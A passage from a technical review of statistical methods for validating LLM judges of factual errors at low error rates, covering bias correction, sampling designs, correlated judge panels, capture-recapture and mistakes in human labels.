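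| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.0196 × (1 − 0.181) = 0.0160 | 0.82 | 2,470 |

Only the tuned form improves on using the human labels alone, and it reduces the number of labels needed by just 18%. At the pace of the HalluHard students, that saves about 45 of 250 hours of labeling. The actual saving would be slightly smaller, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same few errors.

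The rarity of errors limits the savings in human labels more than the judge's quality does. If half the claims were wrong, the same judge would save 26% of the labels with Rogan-Gladen and 58% with the tuned method.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ranking of the three judge-based methods holds generally. In large samples, tuned prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the plain form, which is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen. For yes-or-no verdicts, no standard method can be more precise than the tuned form without further assumptions.

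### When a judge beats people

Lee and colleagues ask when a developer with a fixed number of human labels should use them to calibrate a judge rather than to count errors directly. They answer this for the Rogan-Gladen estimator with unlimited judged output. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, calibration is never better when both are below about 85%. When both are 90%, calibration is better if between 17% and 83% of items are wrong. For the example judge, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it is better if between 12.5% and 67.5% are wrong.

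An error rate of 2% is far outside these ranges. To win at that rate, a judge would need sensitivity and specificity both above 98%, or specificity above 99.1% with sensitivity at 80%.

Lee and colleagues then tested seven real judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, using comparisons that involved an old model, Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough to beat human counting at any win rate, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Both tests concern preferences, where the two outcomes are often fairly balanced, so a judge that is accurate enough for them may still be useless when the error rate is 2%.

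A judge that fails this test may still be useful. When the human labels come from a random sample, Rogan-Gladen needs (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times as many labels as human counting, and the tuned method needs 1 − ρ² times as many. Rogan-Gladen breaks even with human counting when ρ² is one half, where the tuned method needs only half as many labels. A developer who can label a random sample of the output being evaluated therefore has no good reason to use Rogan-Gladen.

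### What the simulations tested

The simulations in these papers mostly use error rates well above 2%. Lee and colleagues varied the true rate from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. Their judge had 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and they used 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones. Across 10,000 repetitions, intervals around the raw count almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But the labelled set always held 100 wrong and 100 correct items. At an error rate of 5%, people would have to read about 2,000 random items to find 100 wrong ones.

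Chen and colleagues drew their labels at random, which is more realistic. They simulated 2,000 items, of which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200, with error rates from 10% to 90% and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were each 60%, 70% or 80%. They ran each setting 1,000 times. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the tuned method's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the plain method's. When both were 60%, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned method's. They tested no error rate below 10% and no judge with the high specificity needed when errors are rare.

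They also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models, two judges, and human labels on a random tenth. Across 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for a win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 27 to 30 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 35 to 44 |
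| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 |

Chen and colleagues left out the obvious comparison with counting the human votes and ignoring the judge. With 41 to 49 labels, the textbook formula gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. So the judges seem to have added no precision here, even with the best method and win rates near 50%.

### Limiting the judge's rates

With so few labels, a method can sometimes gain precision by accepting a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood uses both the human-labelled items and the items only the judge has read to find the combination of error rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes the observed counts most probable. In large samples it is as precise as tuned prediction-powered inference. The constrained version first uses the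 labelled items to calculate 75% credible intervals for the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Each interval contains the true value with 75% probability, given the data and a neutral starting assumption. The method then searches only within those intervals, so a few odd labels cannot pull the judge's rates to implausible values.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, on unsafe chatbot replies, and in simulations with error rates of 40% to 60% and 10,000 judged items. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than the other methods'. A version that sorts items into groups by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%.

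An appendix covers error rates as low as 1% and 2%, with 25, 50 or 100 labels. The table below shows the results for 100 labels. The typical error is the square root of the reported mean squared error, and the last column gives the theoretical figure for counting errors in the same 100 labels without a judge.

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | True error rate | Average estimate | Typical error, constrained method | Typical error, human counting |
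|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 99% | 1% | 1.84% | 7.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 99% and 99% | 2% | 2.14% | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 70% and 70% | 1% | 1.80% | 7.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 70% and 70% | 2% | 2.55% | 4.8 points | 1.4 points |

The constrained method beats human counting in only one row, with a nearly perfect judge. At a true rate of 1%, always guessing zero would be more accurate. The averages are close to the truth, so a few of the 1,000 repetitions must have been far off. A likely reason is that 37% of random samples of 100 contain no errors when the true rate is 1%. Such a sample gives no information about sensitivity, so a high flagged share could mean many errors or many false alarms. Shen and colleagues warn that the method has little information to use when the labelled set contains few errors. The gains of 9% and 30% come from much more balanced data, so they are weak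 evidence for a developer with a 2% error rate.

### Carrying a judge's rates to a new system

Rogan-Gladen's one advantage over prediction-powered inference is that it can in principle reuse a sensitivity and specificity measured once, while prediction-powered inference needs a new random sample of labeled outputs from every model the developer measures.

Suppose a developer has human labels for a benchmark on which half the claims are wrong, and uses them to estimate the error rate of everyday output, where the true rate is 2%. If the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity on both, Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 2%. The plain prediction-powered method gives 14%, because the judge flags only 42.5% of the benchmark claims when 50% are wrong, and the method adds this 7.5-point shortfall to the 6.5% that the judge flags in everyday output. The tuned version gives 22%. Lee and colleagues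 ran a simulation where half the test items were correct and the share in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. They also found that Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, unlike the alternatives.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, argue that developers generally cannot reuse a judge's rates like this. They study judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. Such a judge may do well on short runs and badly on long ones, so an agent with longer runs gets a different sensitivity and specificity, even if the judge never learns which agent it is grading. They derive the resulting bias in the corrected rate. In the terms used here it is

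bias = [*e* × (new Se − old Se) + (1 − *e*) × (old Sp − new Sp)] ÷ (old Se + old Sp − 1).

If the example judge's specificity drops from 95% to 93% on a new model, a true error rate of 2% is estimated as 4.6%. A second model with a true rate of 4% would then look better than the first if the judge's specificity on it were still 95%. If sensitivity drops from 80% to 60% instead, the 2% rate is estimated as 1.5%.

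In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the correction the exact average rates from the calibration data, so all the remaining error came from applying those averages to individual agents. The corrected success rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and ranking the agents by them gave the wrong order in all 250 repetitions. Because the researchers built the differences between agents into the simulation, it shows how large the error can get but doesn't establish its usual size.

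The evidence from real data is an earlier analysis, cited but not rerun, of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled web-browsing runs. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest. This recognition rate corresponds to specificity for a factuality judge, and a drop anywhere near that size would make a correction at low error rates meaningless. The analysis does not establish that length itself caused the drop.

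The two papers are mathematically consistent. Which one applies depends on whether the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new output as on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues assume that they are and that only the error rate changes. Under this assumption, the formula of Ameur and colleagues gives a bias of zero. Lee and colleagues concede, however, that response length, style or prompt type could break the assumption.

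Their own results hint that a judge's error rates do differ between models. If the rates were the same for every model, the judge's raw scores would rise with the true scores and, apart from chance, would rank the models correctly without correction. In 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data, the raw scores from Gemini 3 Flash never ranked six models in the same order as human votes. The splits overlap heavily, so one unlucky dataset could also explain this. With the correction, the order was right in 37 splits.

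The assumption looks doubtful for factuality. In HalluHard, for example, web search removed mostly crude errors, so a judge calibrated on answers without search would probably have lower sensitivity on answers with search. Specificity could also change, for instance if a new model writes about more obscure subjects, where the judge struggles to find evidence for true claims.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's rates separately for different kinds of output, such as short and long responses, but this requires many more labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the new agent's runs fell into combinations with at least five successes and five failures. With 4,800 labels, 80% did.

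They recommend labelling a random sample of the new system's output instead. They combine these labels with the judge's verdicts in much the same way as tuned prediction-powered inference, which kept the bias below 0.3 points in the four-agent simulation. This method works whatever the judge's rates are on the new system, provided the human labels are correct. At a 2% error rate, though, it needs about 2,470 labels for each new system to reach a margin of half a point, unless the developer has a more efficient way to choose which claims people label.

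## Sampling theory: choosing which outputs people should label

When people label a random sample, nearly all their labels go to correct claims. In the 1,000-claim example, labeling 65 random claims would find one or two errors, while the 65 claims that the judge flags contain 16. Developers are therefore tempted to label only the flagged claims.

Those labels measure precision correctly, at 16 out of 65, but they include none of the errors that the judge missed, so its sensitivity looks like 100% when it is really 80%. Its specificity looks like 0%, because the only correct claims in the labelled set are the 49 false alarms.

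### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a positive test result makes a patient more likely to get the definitive examination, such as a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found |
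|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the 5 cancers found in that group represent about 50, and the 50 found after abnormal scans represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%, and specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

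According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found verification bias in 54% of them. This bias also arises in validating factuality judges when annotators only accept or reject errors that a model has proposed.

Checking every claim does not help if the checks differ in quality. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. A developer would make this mistake if experts researched the claims the judge flagged while someone else skimmed the rest.

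### Weighting a sample of the unflagged claims

The fix is to also label a random sample of the unflagged claims, and to weight each labelled claim by 1 divided by its chance of selection. This is called inverse-probability weighting. If people label all 65 flagged claims and a random 100 of the 935 unflagged ones, each flagged claim counts once and each unflagged claim in the sample counts 9.35 times.

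The estimated number of missed errors is now right on average, but any single sample can be far off:

| Missed errors in the sample | Chance | Estimated missed errors | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 9.35 | 63% |
| 2 or more | 6% | 18.7 or more | 46% or less |

No possible estimate is close to the true 80%. Most of the time the developer would find nothing and report that the judge is perfect, but a single unlucky claim in the sample would lower the estimate by 37 points.

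Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% from 435 women, of whom 122 had the definitive examination. If one woman with a negative test had turned out to have the disease, the figure would have been 70%. Bootstrap intervals do not reflect this instability, because resampling data without a missed case cannot produce one. In simulated screening studies with 5,000 participants, 10% of them verified, 95% bootstrap intervals for overall test accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time. Cronin and Vickers suggest planning for a random sample of negatives large enough to contain an adequate number of missed cases.

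Weighting also requires the developer to know each claim's chance of selection, so the developer can't use unflagged claims that somebody happened to read. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend audits with known sampling probabilities. They add a confidence sequence, a running interval that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so that people can stop labelling as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

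### Two-stage designs

Kim turns this approach into a plan that a developer can draw up in advance. In the first stage the judge reads all *N* items, and in the second people label some of them, each with a known probability π. The developer also predicts every human label from the judge's verdict. In the example, a sensible prediction is the chance that the claim is wrong, which is 16/65 for a flagged claim and 4/935 for an unflagged one. The estimated error rate is then

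(1/*N*) × [sum of all predictions + sum over labelled items of (label − prediction) ÷ π].

Here a label is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct claim. This estimator is called doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The developer sets the probabilities, so a bad judge makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. With equal probabilities, the estimator is essentially the tuned form of prediction-powered inference.

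To plan the study, the developer first works out *n*\*, the number of labels needed without a judge. Kim's variance formula for equal probabilities is

σ²/*n*\* ≈ (1/*N*) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − ρ²)],

where σ² is the variance of the human labels and ρ is their correlation with the predictions. Solving it for the number of human labels gives

*n* = *N*(1 − ρ²) ÷ (*N*/*n*\* − ρ²).

As the judge scores more outputs, *n* falls towards *n*\*(1 − ρ²) but not below it. In Kim's main example, with a ρ² of 0.7 and 2,000 judged items, the number of human labels needed falls from 200 to 65. The judge in the 1,000-claim example would save far fewer labels because its ρ² is 0.18. Developers have to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, they will collect too few labels. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value.

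People can label some kinds of items at a higher rate than others. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with a ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The design that matches 200 labels without a judge using the fewest labels takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a lopsided design that needs 195 labels, but labeling both groups at the same rate would need only about 101. Across the cases Kim tried, the best design saved at most 12.9% of the labels needed with equal rates.

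The saving can be much larger when errors are rare. Kim's example assumes that human labels vary equally in both groups, but here they vary much more among flagged claims, because a quarter of those are wrong and almost none of the unflagged ones are. The general rule is to sample each group at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of its labels, which is 0.43 for flagged claims and 0.065 for unflagged ones. To estimate the error rate, people should therefore label flagged claims at 6.6 times the rate of unflagged ones.

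Estimating sensitivity is different. With *n*₁ flagged and *n*₀ unflagged claims labelled, precision *P* and a share *q* of the unflagged claims wrong, the variance of estimated sensitivity is approximately

[Se(1 − Se)]² × [(1 − *P*)/(*P* × *n*₁) + (1 − *q*)/(*q* × *n*₀)].

In the example, (1 − *P*)/*P* is about 3 and (1 − *q*)/*q* is about 233, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged claims. The next table gives the number of labels each design needs if the judge has read unlimited output:

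| Design | Error rate to within 0.5 points | Sensitivity to within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, judge ignored | 3,010 | 3,100 |
| Random sample, combined with the judge's verdicts | 2,470 | 2,910 |
| Best split between flagged and unflagged | 1,220 (385 flagged, 835 unflagged) | 2,840 (290 flagged, 2,550 unflagged) |

Oversampling flagged claims cuts the work of estimating an error rate by about 60%, from 250 hours to 100 at the HalluHard students' pace. This is a much better use of the judge than any of the corrections applied to a random sample. The 60% figure is somewhat optimistic, since 835 unflagged claims would contain only three or four missed errors and the usual confidence interval would be rough. Oversampling saves less than a tenth of the labels when estimating the same judge's sensitivity, because the errors it missed are scattered among hundreds of correct claims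 and its verdicts can't be used to find them.

### Looking where the judge is unsure

The judge's confidence might give such a hint. If the least confident tenth of the unflagged claims contained three of the four missed errors, people could label that tenth more heavily, and estimating sensitivity would take about 1,700 labels instead of 2,840. Using confidence would not reduce the number of labels needed if the missed errors were spread evenly across confidence levels.

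The evidence for using a judge's confidence to choose a sample is mixed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a classifier that scores text against written criteria and returns probabilities instead of an explanation. They tested it on seven sets of human ratings. A randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 57% to 70% of the time on six sets and 49% of the time on the seventh. Guessing would give 50%. Confidence is therefore of some use for choosing a sample, but many of the wrong verdicts had high confidence.

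Disagreement among several judges might also help in choosing which outputs people should label. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was taken to be the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The judges' majority answer was wrong on 9% of the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, and on about 37% of the other pairs.

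Disputed items should therefore get more labels, but undisputed items still need some. All nine judges gave the same wrong answer on 29 pairs, and a developer who sent only disputed items to people would never find these errors. A test set built from disputed outputs, such as FaithBench, also leaves out the errors every detector misses.

To validate several judges at once, the developer can group claims by their combination of verdicts, label a random sample from each group and weight each group separately. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction of this kind for three screening tests.

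### Accepting only confident verdicts

Some developers would rather use the judge's verdict where it is confident and send the remaining cases to people. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, add a statistical guarantee to this. Their judge first evaluates an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain it abstains and marks the case for human review. (They did not carry out the human review.)

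The developer sets the thresholds on labelled data. For each candidate pair of thresholds, the method counts the accepted verdicts and the mistakes among them, then calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true mistake rate compatible with those counts at 95% confidence. The method chooses the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound below a target. The guarantee strictly holds only for thresholds fixed in advance, so Badshah and colleagues also report a more conservative version that accounts for the search over threshold pairs.

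They tested four small judges on answers by two models to four sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, with 2,000 questions per set. Average mistake rates stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations, but meeting the target often meant accepting fewer cases. The judges accepted between 14% and 100% of cases with a target of 20%, and between 0% and 21% with a target of 5%. Another model, not people, had decided which answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers.

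A guarantee of this kind means little when errors are rare, because it covers all verdicts together. If 2% of claims are wrong, a judge that never flags anything would meet a 5% error target. A developer who wants protection against missed errors needs a separate bound for the claims the judge passes, which takes many labels. To show that fewer than 0.5% of passed claims are wrong, people would have to label about 600 of them and find no errors.

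### Whether several judges catch more

Experiments with panels of judges give little support for expecting a second judge to find most of the errors that the first one misses. If two judges each missed 20% of errors independently, only 4% would escape both, and people would only have to check the claims that either judge flagged.

The usual measure is the effective number of judges. It applies the design effect, introduced above for claims from the same response, to judges instead:

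effective number = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ],

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between their mistakes. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Kohli allowed for some pairs being harder than others, as measured by human disagreement, and this explained only 7% of the shortfall.

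Other panels give similar results:

| Panel | Correlation of mistakes | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |

*SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Changing the model therefore adds more independence than changing the prompt. But even the best models from different companies share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet all three made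 the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Leading models shared far fewer mistakes with the small open models (correlation 0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was still less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three leading models alone (93.3%), because the small models are often wrong. Their inaccuracy matters less for finding missed errors than for voting. A weak judge that makes different mistakes can point people to claims that a strong judge passed, although they would also have to review its false alarms.

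These experiments mostly concern preferences and sentence pairs, and judges may share fewer mistakes on factual claims. However, the limited evidence on factuality is not encouraging. Hossain and colleagues tried two methods that discount votes from judges with shared weaknesses, and neither beat a plain majority vote on eight factuality datasets.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The overlap between the errors that two judges catch might show how many errors both miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population this way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half the population. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers miss.

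For two judges, people first check every claim that either judge flagged, to remove the false alarms. Suppose the first judge caught *L*₁ real errors, the second caught *L*₂, and both caught *a* of them. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study of two disease-reporting systems, uses Chapman's version of the estimate, which works better for small numbers:

total errors = (*L*₁ + 1)(*L*₂ + 1) ÷ (*a* + 1) − 1.

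The first judge's sensitivity is *L*₁ divided by this total. In the example, the first judge catches 16 of the 20 errors. Suppose a second judge catches 15. The estimate then depends on how many errors both of them catch:

| Caught by both | Found by either | Estimated total | 95% interval | Estimated sensitivity of the first judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, as expected if they are independent | 19 | 19.9 | 17.6 to 22.2 | 80% |
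| 14 | 17 | 17.1 | 16.4 to 17.9 | 93% |
| 15, so the second judge adds nothing | 16 | 16 | 16 to 16 | 100% |

The method works well when the judges are independent. If they share blind spots, it underestimates the number of errors, and the confidence interval narrows as the underestimate grows. Two judges with identical blind spots would flag the same errors, so the method would estimate that they had missed none.

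This happens because capture-recapture treats the errors that one judge caught as a fair sample of all errors, when they are usually the easier ones. If two unrelated judges each catch all of ten obvious errors and 60% of ten subtle ones, each has a sensitivity of 80%, but estimating sensitivity from their overlap would give 85%, because both catch all the obvious errors.

Epidemiologists know this weakness well. Earlier reviews cited by Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) called the use of capture-recapture in epidemiology an "act of faith". *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes the warning that neither independence nor equal chances of detection can be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because checking for dependence always takes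 one more source than making the estimate. A third source does not guarantee a good estimate. The 2016 paper, *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, simulated 5,000 cases of disease and three surveillance systems, and compared five methods under eight patterns of dependence. None was unbiased under all eight. Under the most complex pattern, the methods that modelled dependence came within 20% to 30% of the true total.

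Rao and Callison-Burch measured how strongly judges depend on each other using HealthBench, where physicians had decided whether chatbot replies to health questions met criteria such as a required behaviour. The judge Jev made 92 mistakes, and three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judged the same cases. These models repeated Jev's mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts. As a baseline, they gave that wrong answer 27.5% of the time on other cases with the same criterion and correct label.

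The overlap was greatest where Jev was most confident. On its 12 most confident mistakes on HealthBench, the language models made the same mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, when 10 were expected. Disputed labels probably don't explain this, because the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12. Sending only uncertain cases to a second judge or to people would miss these mistakes.

HealthBench criteria are not factual claims, and the 92 mistakes include false alarms as well as missed problems. But the two rates give a sense of how wrong a capture-recapture estimate could be. If a second judge missed 27.5% of all errors and 55.8% of the errors that the first judge missed, the first judge's true sensitivity of 80% would appear to be about 88%, and the method would estimate about two missed errors instead of four.

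If judges tend to miss the same errors, as they did in all these experiments, capture-recapture gives at best an upper limit on sensitivity. An estimate of 70% would then be good evidence that a judge misses many errors, but even a 95% estimate would be only weak evidence that it misses few. To find out how many errors no judge catches, people have to label a random sample of the claims that no judge flagged.

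## Re-annotation studies: how often the human labels are wrong

Human annotators overlook errors and also mark correct claims as wrong, but all the methods so far assume their labels are correct. When errors are rare, a handful of such mistakes can make a validation's results unreliable.

Suppose people label the 1,000 claims in the example, miss 6 of the 20 errors and wrongly mark 10 of the 980 correct claims as errors. Their labels are right for 98.4% of the claims. A perfect judge would flag exactly the 20 real errors. Those include only 14 of the 24 claims that people marked, so the judge's measured sensitivity would be 58%. Its measured precision would be 70%, because people marked only 14 of its 20 flags.

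The same people would do much less damage on a benchmark where half the claims are wrong:

| | 2% of claims wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors that people mark | 14 of 20 | 350 of 500 |
| Correct claims that people mark | 10 of 980 | 5 of 500 |
| Measured sensitivity of a perfect judge | 58% | 99% |
| Measured precision of a perfect judge | 70% | 70% |

Wrongly marking 1% of correct claims as errors is harmless on the balanced benchmark, but at a 2% error rate it lowers a perfect judge's measured sensitivity by 42 points. These wrong marks are easy to fix because a second person only has to recheck the 24 marked claims, whereas finding the 6 missed errors means rereading the other 976.

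Errors that annotators miss can also make a judge look better than it is. If a judge catches the 14 errors that annotators found and misses the 6 that they missed, its true sensitivity is 70%, but it would score 100% against the human labels once the 10 wrong marks were removed. Even prediction-powered inference would then estimate the error rate at 1.4% instead of 2%.

### Errors that annotators overlooked

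Peisakhovsky and colleagues first tried to build the FINAL benchmark from existing labels. They took 1,650 summaries from DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained what was inconsistent in each summary. These explanations often left errors out, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to list as many candidate errors as it could, then accepted or rejected each one themselves.

Of the 500 summaries labeled "consistent", 128 turned out to contain errors and 284 kept that label in the finished benchmark. The other 88 were among 181 examples that the reviewers removed because they could not decide whether a suspected error was real. Across the whole set, the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the original annotators had found roughly 76% of the errors now on record. They found a smaller share of all errors if some escaped both them and GPT-4o.

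Wrong marks were much less common. In a sample of 655 recorded errors, Peisakhovsky and colleagues found 21 (3%) that were not errors. But the sample came only from summaries that people had labelled inconsistent, where real errors are common enough to easily outnumber wrong marks, as in the right-hand column of the table.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found errors that human annotators had missed in two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check every summary, and two of the researchers then reviewed 141 cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree. In 44 of these, both models reported an error in a summary that people had labelled consistent, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 43. In another 40, both models passed a summary that people had labelled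 inconsistent, and the reviewers agreed with the models in only 27. The reviewers could see the models' reasoning, which probably made them more willing to agree.

### One label for a whole summary

Many benchmarks have only one human label per summary. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful (inconsistent with the source). In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators instead accept a summary when most of it is right.

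To test this, Zhang and colleagues needed a verdict on each sentence. The benchmarks did not include these, so the team used five open language models as judges, scoring a supported sentence 1 and an unsupported one 0. The strict rule corresponds to the minimum of these scores, which is 1 only if every sentence is supported. The mean is the share of supported sentences. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The team measured which of the two correlates better with the human labels. If annotators followed the strict rule and the judge were perfect, the minimum would match the labels exactly and the mean would not.

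Real judges make mistakes, and one false alarm drops the minimum sentence score from 1 to 0 but barely changes the mean for a long summary. Zhang and colleagues prove that with strict annotators the minimum still correlates better than the mean, provided the judge's error rate per sentence stays below a threshold. The threshold is 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and 50% for DiverSumm and HaluEval. They labelled 25 random summaries from each benchmark by hand and estimated the judges' error rates at 10% to 29%, below the threshold for each benchmark.

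The margin on AggreFact-Other is less certain than it looks because only 28 of the sampled sentences were usable. Over half were unclear or fragments. The weakest judge got about 8 of the 28 wrong, which gives a Wilson interval of 15% to 47% for its error rate. The proof also assumes that a judge is equally likely to flag a supported sentence and to pass an unsupported one, and that its mistakes on different sentences are independent.

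The mean correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks. On HaluEval, the largest judge's correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum.

The manual check that followed is more convincing than the correlations. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged a sentence, and reviewed up to 25 per benchmark:

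| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries with a flag from all five judges | Flagged sentences reviewed | Real errors | Supported after all | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 | 1 | 2 |

In total, 61 of 78 flagged sentences were real errors and only 6 were clearly supported. The review page hid the judges' verdicts but asked for labels only on flagged sentences, so a reviewer who knew the design could guess the verdicts. Mixing in unflagged sentences would have prevented this. Some of the HaluEval errors are leftover website text in the summaries, which is weak evidence of how annotators weigh good sentences against bad ones.

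Annotators may not be averaging. An annotator who follows the strict rule but notices each bad sentence only 70% of the time would pass 30% of summaries with one error and 9% of summaries with two, so the labels would track the number of bad sentences without any averaging. The effect on validating a judge is much the same, because the wrong labels fall mostly on texts with a single error, and when errors are rare, nearly all faulty texts have only one. With ten independent claims per response and 2% of claims wrong, about nine in ten faulty responses contain exactly one error.

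People still miss some errors when they label each sentence separately. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on about 10,000 individually labelled sentences, splitting each into smaller claims, and the mean correlated better in all ten comparisons. They then checked 20 sentences that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges rejected some part, and confirmed an error in 9. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386. Another reported unanimous support for a resolution, but the source only records that "the ayes have it".

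### Annotators who agree and still miss errors

High agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are good, though researchers often assume it does. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) provides a counterexample. Its dataset contains 96 summaries written by language models, three for each of 32 short stories from Reddit.

The share of summaries judged faithful depended heavily on who labelled them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, called 97% of the summaries faithful, while freelancers from Upwork called 64% faithful and the researchers 45%. Subbiah and colleagues then hired three Upwork freelancers to label every sentence. The three agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, and found 35 unfaithful summaries.

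Two further methods showed how much they had missed. Three of the researchers read everything independently and settled their differences by discussion, which took about ten hours. At first all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries. In the "hybrid" method, GPT-4 suggested possible inconsistencies and three new freelancers accepted or rejected them. Subbiah and colleagues accepted every error from the first two methods, removed the false ones from the hybrid method, and ended up with 60 unfaithful summaries:

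| Method | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Found by this method alone | Faithful summaries wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 | 0 (accepted without a filter) |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 4 | 0 (accepted without a filter) |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 6 | 15 |

The group with a kappa of 0.85 had missed 25 of the 60. Kappa measures agreement, and annotators who all skip the same detail still agree. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but the summary says one man did both. Only the hybrid method caught this error.

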